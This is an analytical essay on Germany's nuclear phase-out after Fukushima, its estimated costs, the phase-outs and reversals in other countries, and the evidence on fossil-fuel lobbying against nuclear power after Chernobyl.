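Within a week, a five-point lead for the CDU and FDP in the polls became a narrow deficit. The Greens and SPD won a majority of four seats, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to head a German state. Later polls and the election showed the same shift, so the three-point change between the two polls was probably not just sampling error. Potrafke and Wüthrich conclude that Fukushima changed the outcome, and with a margin that small they are very likely right.

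Still, only about three of the 12.5 points the Greens gained between the two elections came after the accident. They had gained about five by February 2010 and another four over the following year, when Mappus was unpopular and many voters were angry about an expensive plan to rebuild Stuttgart's main station. Mappus then lost credibility by accepting Merkel's reversal. The accident hardly changed the results in the other states that voted in 2011, but it decided this election, which was already close, in a state with four reactors and a pro-nuclear premier.

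Nobody can say how far Merkel acted to save that election. If that was the aim, it failed, and the government still made the closures permanent three months after the vote. Before doing so, it took advice from two commissions. The Reactor Safety Commission, a body of technical experts, reported on 17 May that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been, but found weaknesses in their protection against airliner crashes. The Ethics Commission's 17 members included two bishops, the head of the chemical company BASF and Ortwin Renn, one of the researchers who had described how societies amplify risks. None came from the reactor operators. On 30 May the commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. It accepted that the danger from German reactors had not changed, but argued that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan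 had changed how people saw that danger.

The government followed the Ethics Commission's advice. On 30 June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by fixed dates, the last at the end of 2022. The Left Party voted against the bill because it wanted a faster exit and a ban in the constitution.

### Did Fukushima cause the phase-out?

The 2011 law set about the same final date as the 2002 law had implied. Compared with the 2002 law, the main effect of the Fukushima accident was to close eight reactors at once, some of which had nearly used up their allowances. Every reactor lost eight to 14 years of operation relative to the 2010 law. Glaser stresses in *From Brokdorf to Fukushima* that Germany had been planning for decades to leave nuclear power. The Heinrich Böll Foundation likewise says the accident gave the phase-out new impetus.

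Fukushima led Germany to restore the phase-out, but this might have happened without the accident. The SPD and Greens had promised to repeal the extension, and had asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike it down because the upper house of parliament had not approved it. However, Merkel won the next election, and without the accident she would have had no obvious reason to reverse the extension.

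Fukushima's largest effect was on the phase-out's opponents. One political camp had passed the 2002 law, which lasted until the other camp won. In 2011 both camps voted for closure, and for the next decade no party close to power campaigned to reverse that decision.

AI Impacts concludes that politicians and the public can react decisively to a "warning shot", an accident that frightens people without doing enormous harm. Germany reacted to Fukushima within days, but it already had a tested law to return to, a party that had prepared for such a moment for thirty years, and an opposition committed to closing the plants. The United States had none of these, and the accident barely changed public opinion there.

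### Compensation and the last closures

The utilities failed to stop the phase-out law, but they won compensation for some of their losses. Courts ruled that the 2011 order to shut the Biblis plant had been unlawful because officials had not given its owner, RWE, a proper hearing. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out. It awarded compensation for electricity that companies were entitled to generate under the 2002 law but could not generate before the new fixed shutdown dates, and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. It awarded nothing for the loss of the extra operating years, which it treated as a political gift that parliament could take back. After more litigation, the government settled with four companies in March 2021 for €2.4 billion.

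The old agreement therefore made the new law much cheaper for the government. If the utilities had not accepted limits in 2000, they could have claimed compensation for every year their reactors might still have run.

When Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, the German government reconsidered the deadline for closing the country's last three reactors. The FDP wanted to keep them running for longer, while the Greens, its coalition partner, wanted to close them on time or hold two in reserve. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz overruled both parties and let all three run until mid-April 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. By then a longer extension was hard to arrange, because the operators had planned for closure and had not ordered new fuel, which takes a year or more to make. Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 shut down on 15 April, although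 59 percent of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD called it the wrong decision.

### What the phase-out cost

The best-known estimate of the phase-out's effect comes from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They studied the closure of roughly half of Germany's nuclear capacity in the years after Fukushima. Using hourly records, they trained a machine-learning model to predict each remaining power station's output from conditions such as demand and the supply of wind and solar power. They then used the model to estimate how much those stations would have produced had the closed reactors still been running, and took the difference as the effect of the phase-out. Fossil-fuel plants, mainly coal, and imports from neighbouring countries replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

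The study estimates that the nuclear phase-out costs society €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. AI Impacts lists the components from an earlier version of the study: 1,100 extra deaths a year, $1.6 billion in higher operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage. Germany saved about $0.2 billion a year in nuclear waste and accident risk.

The 1,100 deaths a year are a calculated number, like the predicted cancers from Chernobyl, so anyone who counts those cancers should count these deaths too. On that basis, Germany's nuclear phase-out caused more deaths each year than radiation from Fukushima is likely to cause in total.

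Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. Rough arithmetic supports this. If an accident costs €200 billion, about the scale of official Japanese estimates for Fukushima, closing the eight reactors is worth €3 to €8 billion a year only if they would otherwise have an accident every 25 to 67 years. The world has had three famous accidents in around 20,000 years of combined reactor operation, which for eight reactors means one in about 800 years. An accident in densely populated Germany could cost more, but it would have to cost at least twelve times as much to justify the closures.

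Later estimates are larger and need more care. WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, estimates in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) that the phase-out had caused 950 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026 and 24,000 early deaths. German reactors produced about 140 terawatt-hours in 2010, and their lost output since then totals somewhat more than 1,100 terawatt-hours. The group's carbon figure is roughly what would result if coal had replaced all of that output. But Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced a good part of it, and some of those imports came from cleaner plants.

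Defenders of the phase-out reply that such comparisons leave out its main benefit. They argue that closing reactors made room for wind and solar power and assured investors that nuclear power would not return to compete with them. Clean Energy Wire's *The history of the Energiewende* traces the phase-out and the growth of renewable energy to the same political movement. The coalition that negotiated the phase-out also passed the law that guaranteed prices for renewable power. Renewables grew from about 17 percent of German electricity in 2010 to more than half in 2023, and coal generation roughly halved. If the phase-out sped up the growth of renewables, Jarvis and colleagues overstate its cost, because they assume that Germany would have had the same amount of wind and solar power without it.

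This argument has some merit for the years around 2000, when a government without the Greens might not have passed the price guarantees, but it is much weaker for 2011. Merkel's government had set its renewable targets in 2010, in the same plan that extended the reactors' lives, and kept those targets unchanged after Fukushima. The guaranteed prices did not depend on closing reactors. Coal power would have fallen faster if reactors and renewables had replaced it together.

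In Baden-Württemberg, too, anti-nuclear politics does not appear to have led directly to clean energy. Potrafke and Wüthrich compared the state after 2011 with a weighted average of other German states that had resembled it before then. They found no sign that the Green-led government lowered carbon emissions or raised overall renewable energy use, and the share of wind power fell relative to that average. They suggest that residents' objections and conflicts between climate protection and wildlife protection held the government back.

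### Regret without reversal

By 2026 many leading Germans regretted the exit. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said he regrets it, but he calls it irreversible. Economics minister Katherina Reiche, who is also responsible for energy, appears to have questioned the closures at a conference abroad that spring, though the source, Welborn's *A Government Admitting a Mistake Is the Hardest Thing in the World* (2026), is openly hostile to German energy policy. In November the expert council of the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026).

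Some go further and want the old plants restarted. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes a letter in which former heads of plants including Emsland and Philippsburg asked Merz and Reiche to have the government halt dismantling and change the nuclear law. The former managers relied on a report by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which claims that up to 14 reactors could run again and would attract investors without subsidies. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the website news.de, accepts that a restart within about four years may be technically possible but expects it to cost more than it is worth.

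The managers acknowledge in their letter that one of the main obstacles is that the operators don't want their reactors back. The companies have arranged their business around closure. In 2017 they paid about €24 billion into a state fund that took over responsibility for storing their nuclear waste, and a restart would reopen that settlement. They would also need to hire staff and obtain new licences, knowing that another government could close the plants again. The managers write that other investors are interested and that only the law is stopping them, but nobody can test this claim while the law is in force.

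In parliament, the obstacle to a restart is coalition politics. Merz governs with the SPD, which has opposed nuclear power since 1986. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) proposed a restart in March 2026, according to *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代: 不能再走回頭路* (2026), an article by Taiwan's national news agency, CNA. The CDU and its Bavarian sister party would have a majority with the AfD, but they refuse to govern with it, and relying on its votes to revive nuclear power would probably end their coalition with the SPD. In October a Bundestag committee rejected three other AfD energy motions, which sought to stop the expansion of wind and solar power, according to the Bundestag's *AfD-Anträge gegen Ausbau der erneuerbaren Energien abgelehnt* (2026).

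Meanwhile, Germany is dismantling its closed reactors. Since 2017 the law has required owners to dismantle a closed plant without delay. Before then, they could seal it and dismantle it later. The last three plants received their dismantling licences between April 2023 and September 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus*. In October 2025 demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen. Disposal of the rubble is also disputed. Knödler (2026), in *Abriss der AKW Brokdorf und Brunsbüttel*, reports that the state of Schleswig-Holstein wants to assign debris from two plants to landfills after inspectors have cleared it of significant radioactivity, and that an earlier attempt failed.

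Merz's word "irreversible" is technically too strong, since a company can replace almost anything in a power plant if somebody pays for it. But every pump and pipe that workers cut out raises the price. The Radiant report assumes that dismantling will stop in January 2027. As of October 2026, workers were still dismantling both Isar units, and ntv's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage* (2026) reports that the operator was planning a new use for the site, possibly involving nuclear fusion.

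## Phase-outs in other countries and how many were undone

Germany is unusual in having kept its phase-out. Eight other countries voted against nuclear power, legislated against it or shut down their reactors, and six of them have since changed course, at least officially. Of the other two, Austria has kept its ban and Switzerland will vote in February 2027 on lifting its own. Among the six, Sweden, Belgium and Japan have run reactors that would otherwise have been shut, and South Korea is building new ones, but Italy and Taiwan still generate no nuclear power.

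### Countries that asked the voters

Austria rejected nuclear power in a referendum on 5 November 1978, less than five months before Three Mile Island, the first of the three accidents. It had a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, that had never run. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who called the referendum, wanted to start the reactor and hinted at resigning if he lost, which gave his opponents a second reason to vote no. They won with 50.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and parliament banned nuclear power that December. Austria already got most of its electricity from hydropower, and utilities built a coal plant near Zwentendorf to fill the gap. Supporters of the reactor tried for years to reopen the question, until Chernobyl made that hopeless, so the accidents probably protected a ban they hadn't caused. A constitutional law of 1999 made the ban harder to repeal, and Leicester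 and colleagues still listed Austria in April 2026 among the EU members that outlaw nuclear power.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power. The two slower options, which together won 58 percent of the vote, let utilities finish the reactors they were building, so Sweden went from six reactors to twelve over the next five years. Parliament set 2010 as the end date, dropped that date in 1997, and in June 2010 voted 174 to 172 to let owners replace old reactors, largely for climate reasons.

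Swedish governments forced only two closures, both at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. Owners shut four more reactors between 2015 and 2020 because low electricity prices and a tax on reactor capacity had made them unprofitable. Wind farms now produce more electricity than those four did. Since 2024, Swedish law has allowed any number of reactors, including at new sites, but no company has started to build one.

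In November 1987, Italians voted on three referendum questions about nuclear power. Italian referendums can only repeal existing provisions, so the questions dealt with technical matters, such as who could choose a site, and not with whether to close the plants. The anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 percent on each, as AI Impacts recounts, and by 1990 Italy had no reactors running. It burned more oil and gas and bought electricity from its neighbours, much of it from French reactors. A government elected in 2008 called the exit a terrible mistake that had cost over €50 billion, and planned new plants. Opponents had already secured a referendum on that plan when the Fukushima accident happened, three months before the vote. In June 2011, 94 percent voted against the plan. Fukushima may have mattered most by raising turnout, because a repeal vote counts only if more than half the electorate takes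 part, and none had reached that level since 1995.

Italy's parliament has approved a return to nuclear power. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) reports that the lower house passed the bill in June by 155 votes to 86 and the Senate in September by 81 to 51. The law gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, waste and dismantling, but it doesn't authorise any plants or choose any sites. Limoncelli's *Ritorno al nucleare* (2026) reports that the government hopes to have nuclear power by 2034 and is counting on small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories.

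That date looks optimistic. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) gives industry estimates of €3 to €6 billion for one 300-megawatt unit. That is €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt, roughly what the two new reactors at Vogtle cost, although small reactors are supposed to be cheaper. Michele Governatori of the climate think tank ECCO expects the new rules to reveal how few private investors are interested. Italy also has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants. A June poll found 55 percent in favour of next-generation reactors, but the environment minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, expects another referendum in 2028 or 2029, according to Zazoom's *Nucleare Pichetto* (2026).

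Switzerland's government and parliament decided to leave nuclear power two months after Fukushima. In 2016 voters rejected fixed closing dates, and in 2017 they approved an energy law that bans new reactors. This is closer to a moratorium without an end date than to a phase-out, although people usually call it one. World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026) notes that the four remaining reactors have unlimited licences and still supply about a third of the country's electricity. A fifth reactor closed in 2019 because its owner did not want to pay for upgrades. Switzerland has so far had little nuclear power to replace, but the plan under the law is to use more renewable power, with imports and fossil fuels in the meantime.

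In June 2026 the Swiss parliament backed lifting the ban. The Greens, the Social Democrats and others then gathered signatures to force a popular vote. Officials accepted 78,922, well above the 50,000 required, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull'energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026). The vote is on 28 February, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*. An online poll in 2024 found 53 percent in favour of lifting the ban, which is too close and too old to predict the result. The business and utility alliance campaigning for a yes vote acknowledges that lifting the ban does not mean anyone will build a plant.

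### Countries that decided in parliament or cabinet

Belgium passed its phase-out law in January 2003, seventeen years after Chernobyl, when the Greens were in the governing coalition. The country's seven reactors then produced more than half of its electricity. The law banned new reactors and limited the existing ones to 40 years of operation, so the last would close in 2025. Later governments extended the lives of the three oldest by a decade. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a government that again included the Greens agreed to keep the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. Parliament repealed the law in May 2025, but the other five reactors still closed between 2022 and 2025. Imports, gas, wind and solar power have replaced their output.

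Prime Minister Bart De Wever now wants the state to buy all seven reactors from their French owner, Engie. The two sides missed deadlines in September and November, and World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports a new target of 12 December. De Wever has also prepared draft laws for a forced takeover, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

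At least two of the closed Belgian reactors will probably never restart. In the winter before the repeal, Engie cut samples from the pressure vessels of Doel 3 and Tihange 2 because the authorities wanted to know how to classify the metal as waste. The Brussels Times' *Reactors in Doel and Tihange unlikely to be restarted after vessel sampling* (2026) reports that neither can run again without a new vessel. The two reactors that Belgium kept were off for maintenance from April 2026, which left the country without nuclear power that summer, a year after it repealed its phase-out. BRF's *Tihange 3 und Doel 4 werden ab Winter wieder Strom liefern* gave their return dates as 19 October and 1 November.

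Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) came to power in 2016 promising a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025. Parliament wrote the deadline into the Electricity Act, and voters repealed it in a referendum in November 2018. The repeal made almost no practical difference, because the island's six reactors had 40-year licences and the economics minister said in January 2019 that the government would not extend any of them. The last reactor, Maanshan 2, went offline in May 2025. The government had planned to get half of Taiwan's electricity from imported gas, 30 percent from coal and 20 percent from renewables. Renewables fell short, so the island depended even more on fuel imported by ship.

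The opposition Kuomintang and a smaller ally hold a majority in Taiwan's parliament. Days before Maanshan 2 closed, they changed the law to allow reactors to run for 60 years. In August 2025 they put a restart of the plant to a referendum. The proposal won 74 percent of the vote but failed because too few people turned out. On 28 November 2026 voters approved a second proposal, to abolish the nuclear-free policy, by 7.4 million votes to 4.6 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). It needed yes votes from a quarter of the electorate, about 5 million people.

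Taiwan's second vote was held on the same day as local elections, which parliament had again allowed. Turnout was 62.79 percent, compared with 29.53 percent in 2025, as Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) reports. The share in favour was lower than in the first vote, at 62 percent, though the questions differed, and the result does not show that Taiwanese opinion shifted. The political scientist Wei-hao Huang told the Associated Press that the issue hardly came up in the campaign and that the Kuomintang had used it to bring out its own voters for the local elections, according to ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026).

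The vote alone does not restart any reactors. Taiwan's cabinet still requires assured safety, a solution for the waste and social consensus, and the last is vague enough to justify almost any delay. The state utility, Taipower, applied in March 2026 to reopen Maanshan. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that the regulator finished reviewing the plan in September, but Taipower must still complete safety inspections and earthquake studies. The economics minister has said the plant could restart in 2028 at the earliest. President Lai Ching-te, also of the DPP, has said he would not rule out nuclear power, and the Kuomintang now wants him to apologise for phasing it out, according to Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026).

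South Korea's phase-out was a presidential policy and was never written into law. Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit reactor parts had reduced support for nuclear power, and in 2016 an earthquake struck close to several plants. In June 2017 the new president, Moon Jae-in, announced that the country would build no reactors beyond those under way and would not extend the lives of old ones. He suspended work on two partly built reactors and asked a panel of 471 citizens what to do about them. After a month of study, 59.5 percent wanted to finish them, and he let construction resume. South Korea had 25 reactors when Moon took office and 24 when he left, so it had little output to replace.

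Yoon Suk Yeol won the presidency in March 2022 after campaigning against the phase-out. Within months he cancelled it and revived two planned reactors that Moon had shelved. Moon's party returned to power in June 2025 but did not restore the phase-out, and in January 2026 it confirmed plans for two more large reactors. By then South Korea was also exporting reactors, and that autumn it agreed to build some in the United States.

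### Japan's shutdown without a law

Japan had 54 reactors before Fukushima, and they supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. The country took fourteen months to shut them all off, although AI Impacts writes that it did so immediately. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months. After the accident, local leaders and the government were unwilling to let them start again, so they stopped one at a time, the last on 5 May 2012. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years.

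Japan's cabinet at the time considered ending nuclear power by the 2030s but never made that binding, and its party lost the election of December 2012. Shinzo Abe's new government wanted to restart the reactors. But a new, more independent regulator was already writing stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and every plant had to pass a review. By custom, the owner also needs the consent of the prefecture's governor, and courts have ordered reactors to stop even after the regulator approved them. The first reactor under the new rules restarted in August 2015. Leicester and colleagues counted 15 restarts by April 2026, with owners seeking approval for another 10 reactors. Owners have scrapped 21 of the original 54, including the six at Fukushima Daiichi.

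Expensive imported gas, coal and oil replaced most of the lost output. Electricity prices rose most where utilities had relied most on reactors, by as much as 38 percent. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, uses these regional differences to estimate how far higher prices reduced electricity use, and whether more people died in very cold weather as a result. It concludes that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, mainly because people heated their homes less. These cities hold 28 percent of the population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the rest of the country was affected equally.

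The three economists compared their figure with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and argued that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. Fukushima Prefecture has since certified more than 2,300 disaster-related deaths, so their claim now depends on extending the result from the large cities to everyone else. Some rural areas are colder and rural residents are older, which could make the true effect larger, but many rural homes burn kerosene for heat, which could make it smaller.

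It is also hard to blame the whole price rise on the shutdown. Oil and gas were expensive worldwide in those years, and the yen fell sharply from late 2012, so Japanese electricity prices would have risen anyway. Prices also differed only between ten regional utilities, which is a small number of independent comparisons for this kind of estimate.

People also saved electricity for reasons unrelated to their bills. The government ran large campaigns asking households to use less, with different targets for different regions. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns explained most of the fall in electricity use and raised deaths on very hot days because people turned off their air conditioning. This weakens the case that prices caused the harm, but it does not make the shutdown look any safer, since the campaigns were a response to the shortage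 that the shutdown had caused.

Neither study shows that Japan should have kept every reactor running in 2011. The old safety rules had just failed, and nobody knew how many other plants shared Fukushima's weaknesses. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths by helping poor and elderly people pay for heating. But the cold-weather estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. The shutdown probably caused at least a thousand deaths, and possibly several times that.

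### How long each restraint lasted

The table measures the time from the original decision until a government or parliament formally dropped it, or until December 2026 if none has.

| Country | What made the decision | Plants at the time | Main replacement | How long it lasted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum, then statute, 1978 | One, finished but never started | Coal, hydropower | 48 years so far | Ban in force |
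| Sweden | Advisory referendum, then parliament, 1980 | Six running, six coming | Wind | 30 years; end date dropped after 17 | Six running, new ones legal |
| Italy | Referendums, 1987 and 2011 | Running in 1987, none in 2011 | Gas, oil, imports | 22 years, then 15 | Return law passed, no plants |
| Belgium | Statute, 2003 | Seven running | Imports, gas, renewables | 22 years | Two kept until 2035 |
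| Switzerland | Statute approved by referendum, 2017 | Five running | Little needed so far | 9 years so far | Vote due on 28 February 2027 |
| Taiwan | Cabinet policy, 2016; statute, 2017–18 | Six operable | Gas, coal | 10 years | Voters rejected the policy, no reactor running |
| South Korea | Presidential policy, 2017 | 25 running | Little needed | 5 years | Building more |
| Japan | Regulator and local consent, 2011 | 54 | Gas, coal, oil | 4 years to the first lasting restart | 15 restarted by April |
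| Germany | Statutes, 2002 and 2011 | 19, then 17 | Renewables, coal, imports | 8 years, then 15 so far | All closed, demolition under way |

Phase-outs backed by a referendum lasted longest. Austria's has held for 48 years, Sweden's lasted 30, and Italy's first lasted 22. Laws passed without a referendum lasted 22 years in Belgium and eight in Germany, until the 2010 extension. South Korea's phase-out was a presidential policy and ended under the next president. This order is expected, because a new government can cancel its predecessor's policy in a week, but it needs a majority to repeal a law and takes a political risk if it defies a popular vote.

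But nine countries are far too few to separate the causes. The results of the earliest referendums have also had the most time to last. Austria had abundant hydropower and no running plant to lose, so its ban was easy to keep, while South Korea has no large rivers to dam, no gas pipelines and no neighbour to buy electricity from. Countries with strong opposition to nuclear power were probably also more likely to hold a referendum, so the opposition, rather than the vote, may have made the restraint last. The count also depends on which countries are included. Spain still plans to close its seven reactors between 2027 and 2035, and could end up counted as a phase-out that lasted or as one that was undone.

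A phase-out decision could also last a long time without restraining nuclear power much. Sweden's formally stood for 30 years, during which the country doubled its number of reactors and then closed two. Japan never passed a phase-out law, yet fifteen years after Fukushima it has restarted fewer than half of the reactors it could still use.

The difference between Sweden and Japan suggests that, besides the type of decision, it matters whether a reactor keeps running or stays shut if nobody acts. A Swedish reactor could operate until a government forced it to stop, while a Japanese reactor could not restart until a regulator, a governor and sometimes a judge agreed. Taiwan's reactors closed even after voters had repealed the deadline, because their licences ran out and the government did not renew them. Similarly, in South Korea, the reactor Kori 2 shut down in April 2023 under a president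 who wanted it open, because its operator had not applied for an extension in time while Moon was in office.

The physical state of the plants limits what a reversal can achieve. Japan and Sweden could use reactors that were still intact. Belgium could keep the two reactors it had not yet closed, but is unlikely to restart the two whose vessels Engie cut into. Italy has to build new ones. Taiwan was lucky that its parliament legalised life extensions while its last reactor was still running.

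### What reopened the question

In *Forty years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear power remains key* (2026), Sinan Ulgen, a former Turkish diplomat, attributes the revival to climate targets, insecure fuel supplies and new reactor designs, with data centres as a growing source of demand. Politicians cite all of these in their speeches, but the dates suggest that they did not matter equally.

Climate policy was the first pressure to reverse phase-outs. It helped change Sweden's law in 2010, when gas was plentiful and nobody was planning power stations for artificial intelligence. It also gave parties that had opposed reactors a respectable reason to reconsider, and it made coal harder to accept as a replacement. But it was not enough on its own, since Germany, Belgium and Taiwan all adopted climate targets and kept closing reactors.

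The gas crisis of 2022 had the clearest immediate effect. Belgium's government reversed itself within a month of the invasion of Ukraine, while Germany, facing the same shortage, kept its last reactors for only three and a half extra months. Politics and timing each explain part of the difference. Belgium's two newest reactors had more than three years left before their deadline, enough to negotiate with the owner and plan the work, while Germany's last reactors had less than one year. In South Korea the crisis helped Yoon's argument for ending the phase-out, but he had made that promise before the war began.

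In 2026, war in the Middle East disrupted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Taiwan was badly exposed because it imports almost all its fuel. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that by the end of August, Taipower's gas had cost over NT$70 billion ($2.15 billion) more than it would have at prewar prices, and that business groups were pressing for nuclear restarts. Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, told the Associated Press that the war had made him "100% sure nuclear is coming back".

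The war cannot have started these reversals, though. In May 2025 Belgium repealed its law and Taiwan legalised life extensions, and that August the Swiss government sent parliament its bill. Pichetto Fratin described the Senate vote as the end of a process begun three years earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). The 2026 shock probably increased support for existing plans and made them harder to oppose.

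Demand from data centres is the newest argument for reversing phase-outs, but outside Taiwan it is the weakest explanation for the reversals. Ulgen cites an estimate that the data economy uses about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, a share that could double by 2030. That growth matters where it is concentrated. In Taiwan, the Kuomintang cited the needs of the chip and AI industries when it campaigned for its referendum. In Italy, data centres are one of several sources of forecast demand growth, alongside electric heating and cars.

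In each case the alternatives to nuclear power became more expensive, less reliable or less acceptable, which gave countries more reason to lift their restrictions on it even if people still feared reactors. If gas becomes cheap again, some of the new enthusiasm may fade, especially in countries that have so far changed only their laws.

The most prominent change of mind came from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who said in 2026 that Europe had made a "strategic mistake" by turning away from a reliable and affordable source of low-emission power. She had been labour minister in the German government that closed eight reactors in 2011. Nuclear plants supplied about a third of Europe's electricity in 1990 and now supply about 15 percent. Von der Leyen is right about plants that were already paid for and could have run for decades more, such as those in Germany, but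 "affordable" is harder to defend for new ones. Finland and France, neither of which had phased out nuclear power, both finished their most recent reactors more than a decade late and at several times the original price.

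## How rival energy interests used the fear

Companies that sell coal, oil or gas, and their workers' unions, stand to gain when a country stops building reactors. In the 1960s, well before the three accidents, American coal-mining companies, miners' unions, railways and coal-burning utilities formed a joint lobby against federal support for reactors. Makarin and colleagues argue that Chernobyl made this kind of lobbying more effective, which helps explain why democracies almost stopped building reactors. They have fairly good evidence that rivals exploited the fear, but much weaker evidence that this changed the number of reactors.

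The study is also unfinished. Its full text from July 2024 is labelled "preliminary", and Makarin's web page *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* lists a major revision as still to come.

### Democracies and other states

Makarin and colleagues start with the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They measure the yearly growth in the number of reactors running in each country, then compare average growth before and after Chernobyl. They compare each country with itself, so lasting differences between countries such as France and Pakistan don't affect the result. One version also adjusts for income per person, and another allows each country its own long-run trend. The table shows the estimated change in yearly growth, in reactors per country.

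| Adjustment | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | +0.01 |
| Income per person | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Each country's own trend | −1.01 | −0.30 |

The fall is much larger in democracies in absolute terms, but they had about 20 reactors each in 1985, compared with fewer than four in the other countries. As a share of those fleets, the falls in the last two rows are 5 or 6 percent a year in democracies and about 8 percent elsewhere. By this measure, only the unadjusted version still shows a bigger fall in democracies.

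Grouping countries by how they were governed in 1985 also causes errors. South Korea counts as undemocratic throughout, although it began to democratise in 1987 and kept building reactors. The collapse of the Soviet Union creates an error in the opposite direction, because it stopped construction in several of the "other" countries for reasons unrelated to fear.

Timing is a more serious objection. Reactors that opened in the 1980s had been ordered about a decade earlier, so the count of operating reactors can be a misleading measure of an accident's effect. American utilities had not ordered a reactor for eight years by the time of Chernobyl in 1986, but *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes from the study's charts that Three Mile Island had very little effect on American construction and that Chernobyl ended it.

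Construction starts are a better measure, because they respond sooner to a change of mind. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, studied starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, controlling for each country's energy use and its starts the year before. Starts had already dropped worldwide from 1977. She found that they fell further after Chernobyl, to roughly half of what they would otherwise have been in the affected years, but she found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island.

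Her method makes it easy to blame an accident for any slump that happened to follow it, because for each country she tried 30,504 combinations of how long the effects of three accidents might have lasted and kept the one that fitted best. But she found no worldwide effect for Three Mile Island, so the result for Chernobyl is probably not just an artefact of the method.

Csereklyei's results also differ by country. The effect lasted to the end of her data in Belgium, Canada and Germany, wore off in South Korea by 2005, and never appeared in Japan. In the United States, she found a long slump after Three Mile Island and no additional effect from Chernobyl. This is a problem for Makarin and colleagues because most of their evidence on lobbying comes from the United States, where hardly any new projects were left to stop.

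Democracies were also richer on average, and their demand for electricity was growing more slowly, so adjusting for income deals with only part of the difference. Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, studied when 79 countries connected their first sizeable reactor to the grid. Growth in demand, the size of the economy, dependence on imported energy and ties to a major supplier explained most of the timing, and accidents played only a minor role. By the early 1990s, few countries without reactors had both fast-growing demand and the means to build one. The study covers only first reactors, so it can't explain why countries that already had a fleet stopped adding to it.

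Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues (2020) found in *Nuclear Power Worldwide* that newer entrants to nuclear power tend to be less democratic. But they name exporting countries' geopolitical interests as the main force on the supply side, which has little to do with fear or fossil-fuel lobbying. Democracies may also build more slowly because local governments have more power to delay a plant, an explanation Benson tests in *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. Chernobyl probably reduced building in several democracies, especially in Europe, but the panel doesn't show that democracy was the reason, and it has no data on lobbying.

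### Money and votes in Congress

To look for lobbying directly, Makarin and colleagues matched 37,203 individual House and Senate votes on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014 with campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies. They tested whether the same member voted differently in election cycles when they received more of this money, after accounting for how Congress as a whole voted on each bill.

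Before Chernobyl, members who received more donations voted against nuclear power less often and missed more votes. Afterwards the pattern reversed, and an increase of one unit on the study's donation scale was associated with about 8 percentage points fewer pro-nuclear votes and 8 points more anti-nuclear ones. Nearly all of this came from close votes, in which 40 to 60 percent of members voted yes. The study's estimates add up to a drop of about 27 points in pro-nuclear votes on close bills and 2 points on the rest.

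This fits the idea that money mattered, because donors who wanted results would care most about close votes. But companies choose whom to support. If a member from a coal district turned against reactors after Chernobyl because local voters had, coal companies would have had good reason to donate more. The comparison would come out the same whether the donation followed the member's change of mind or caused it.

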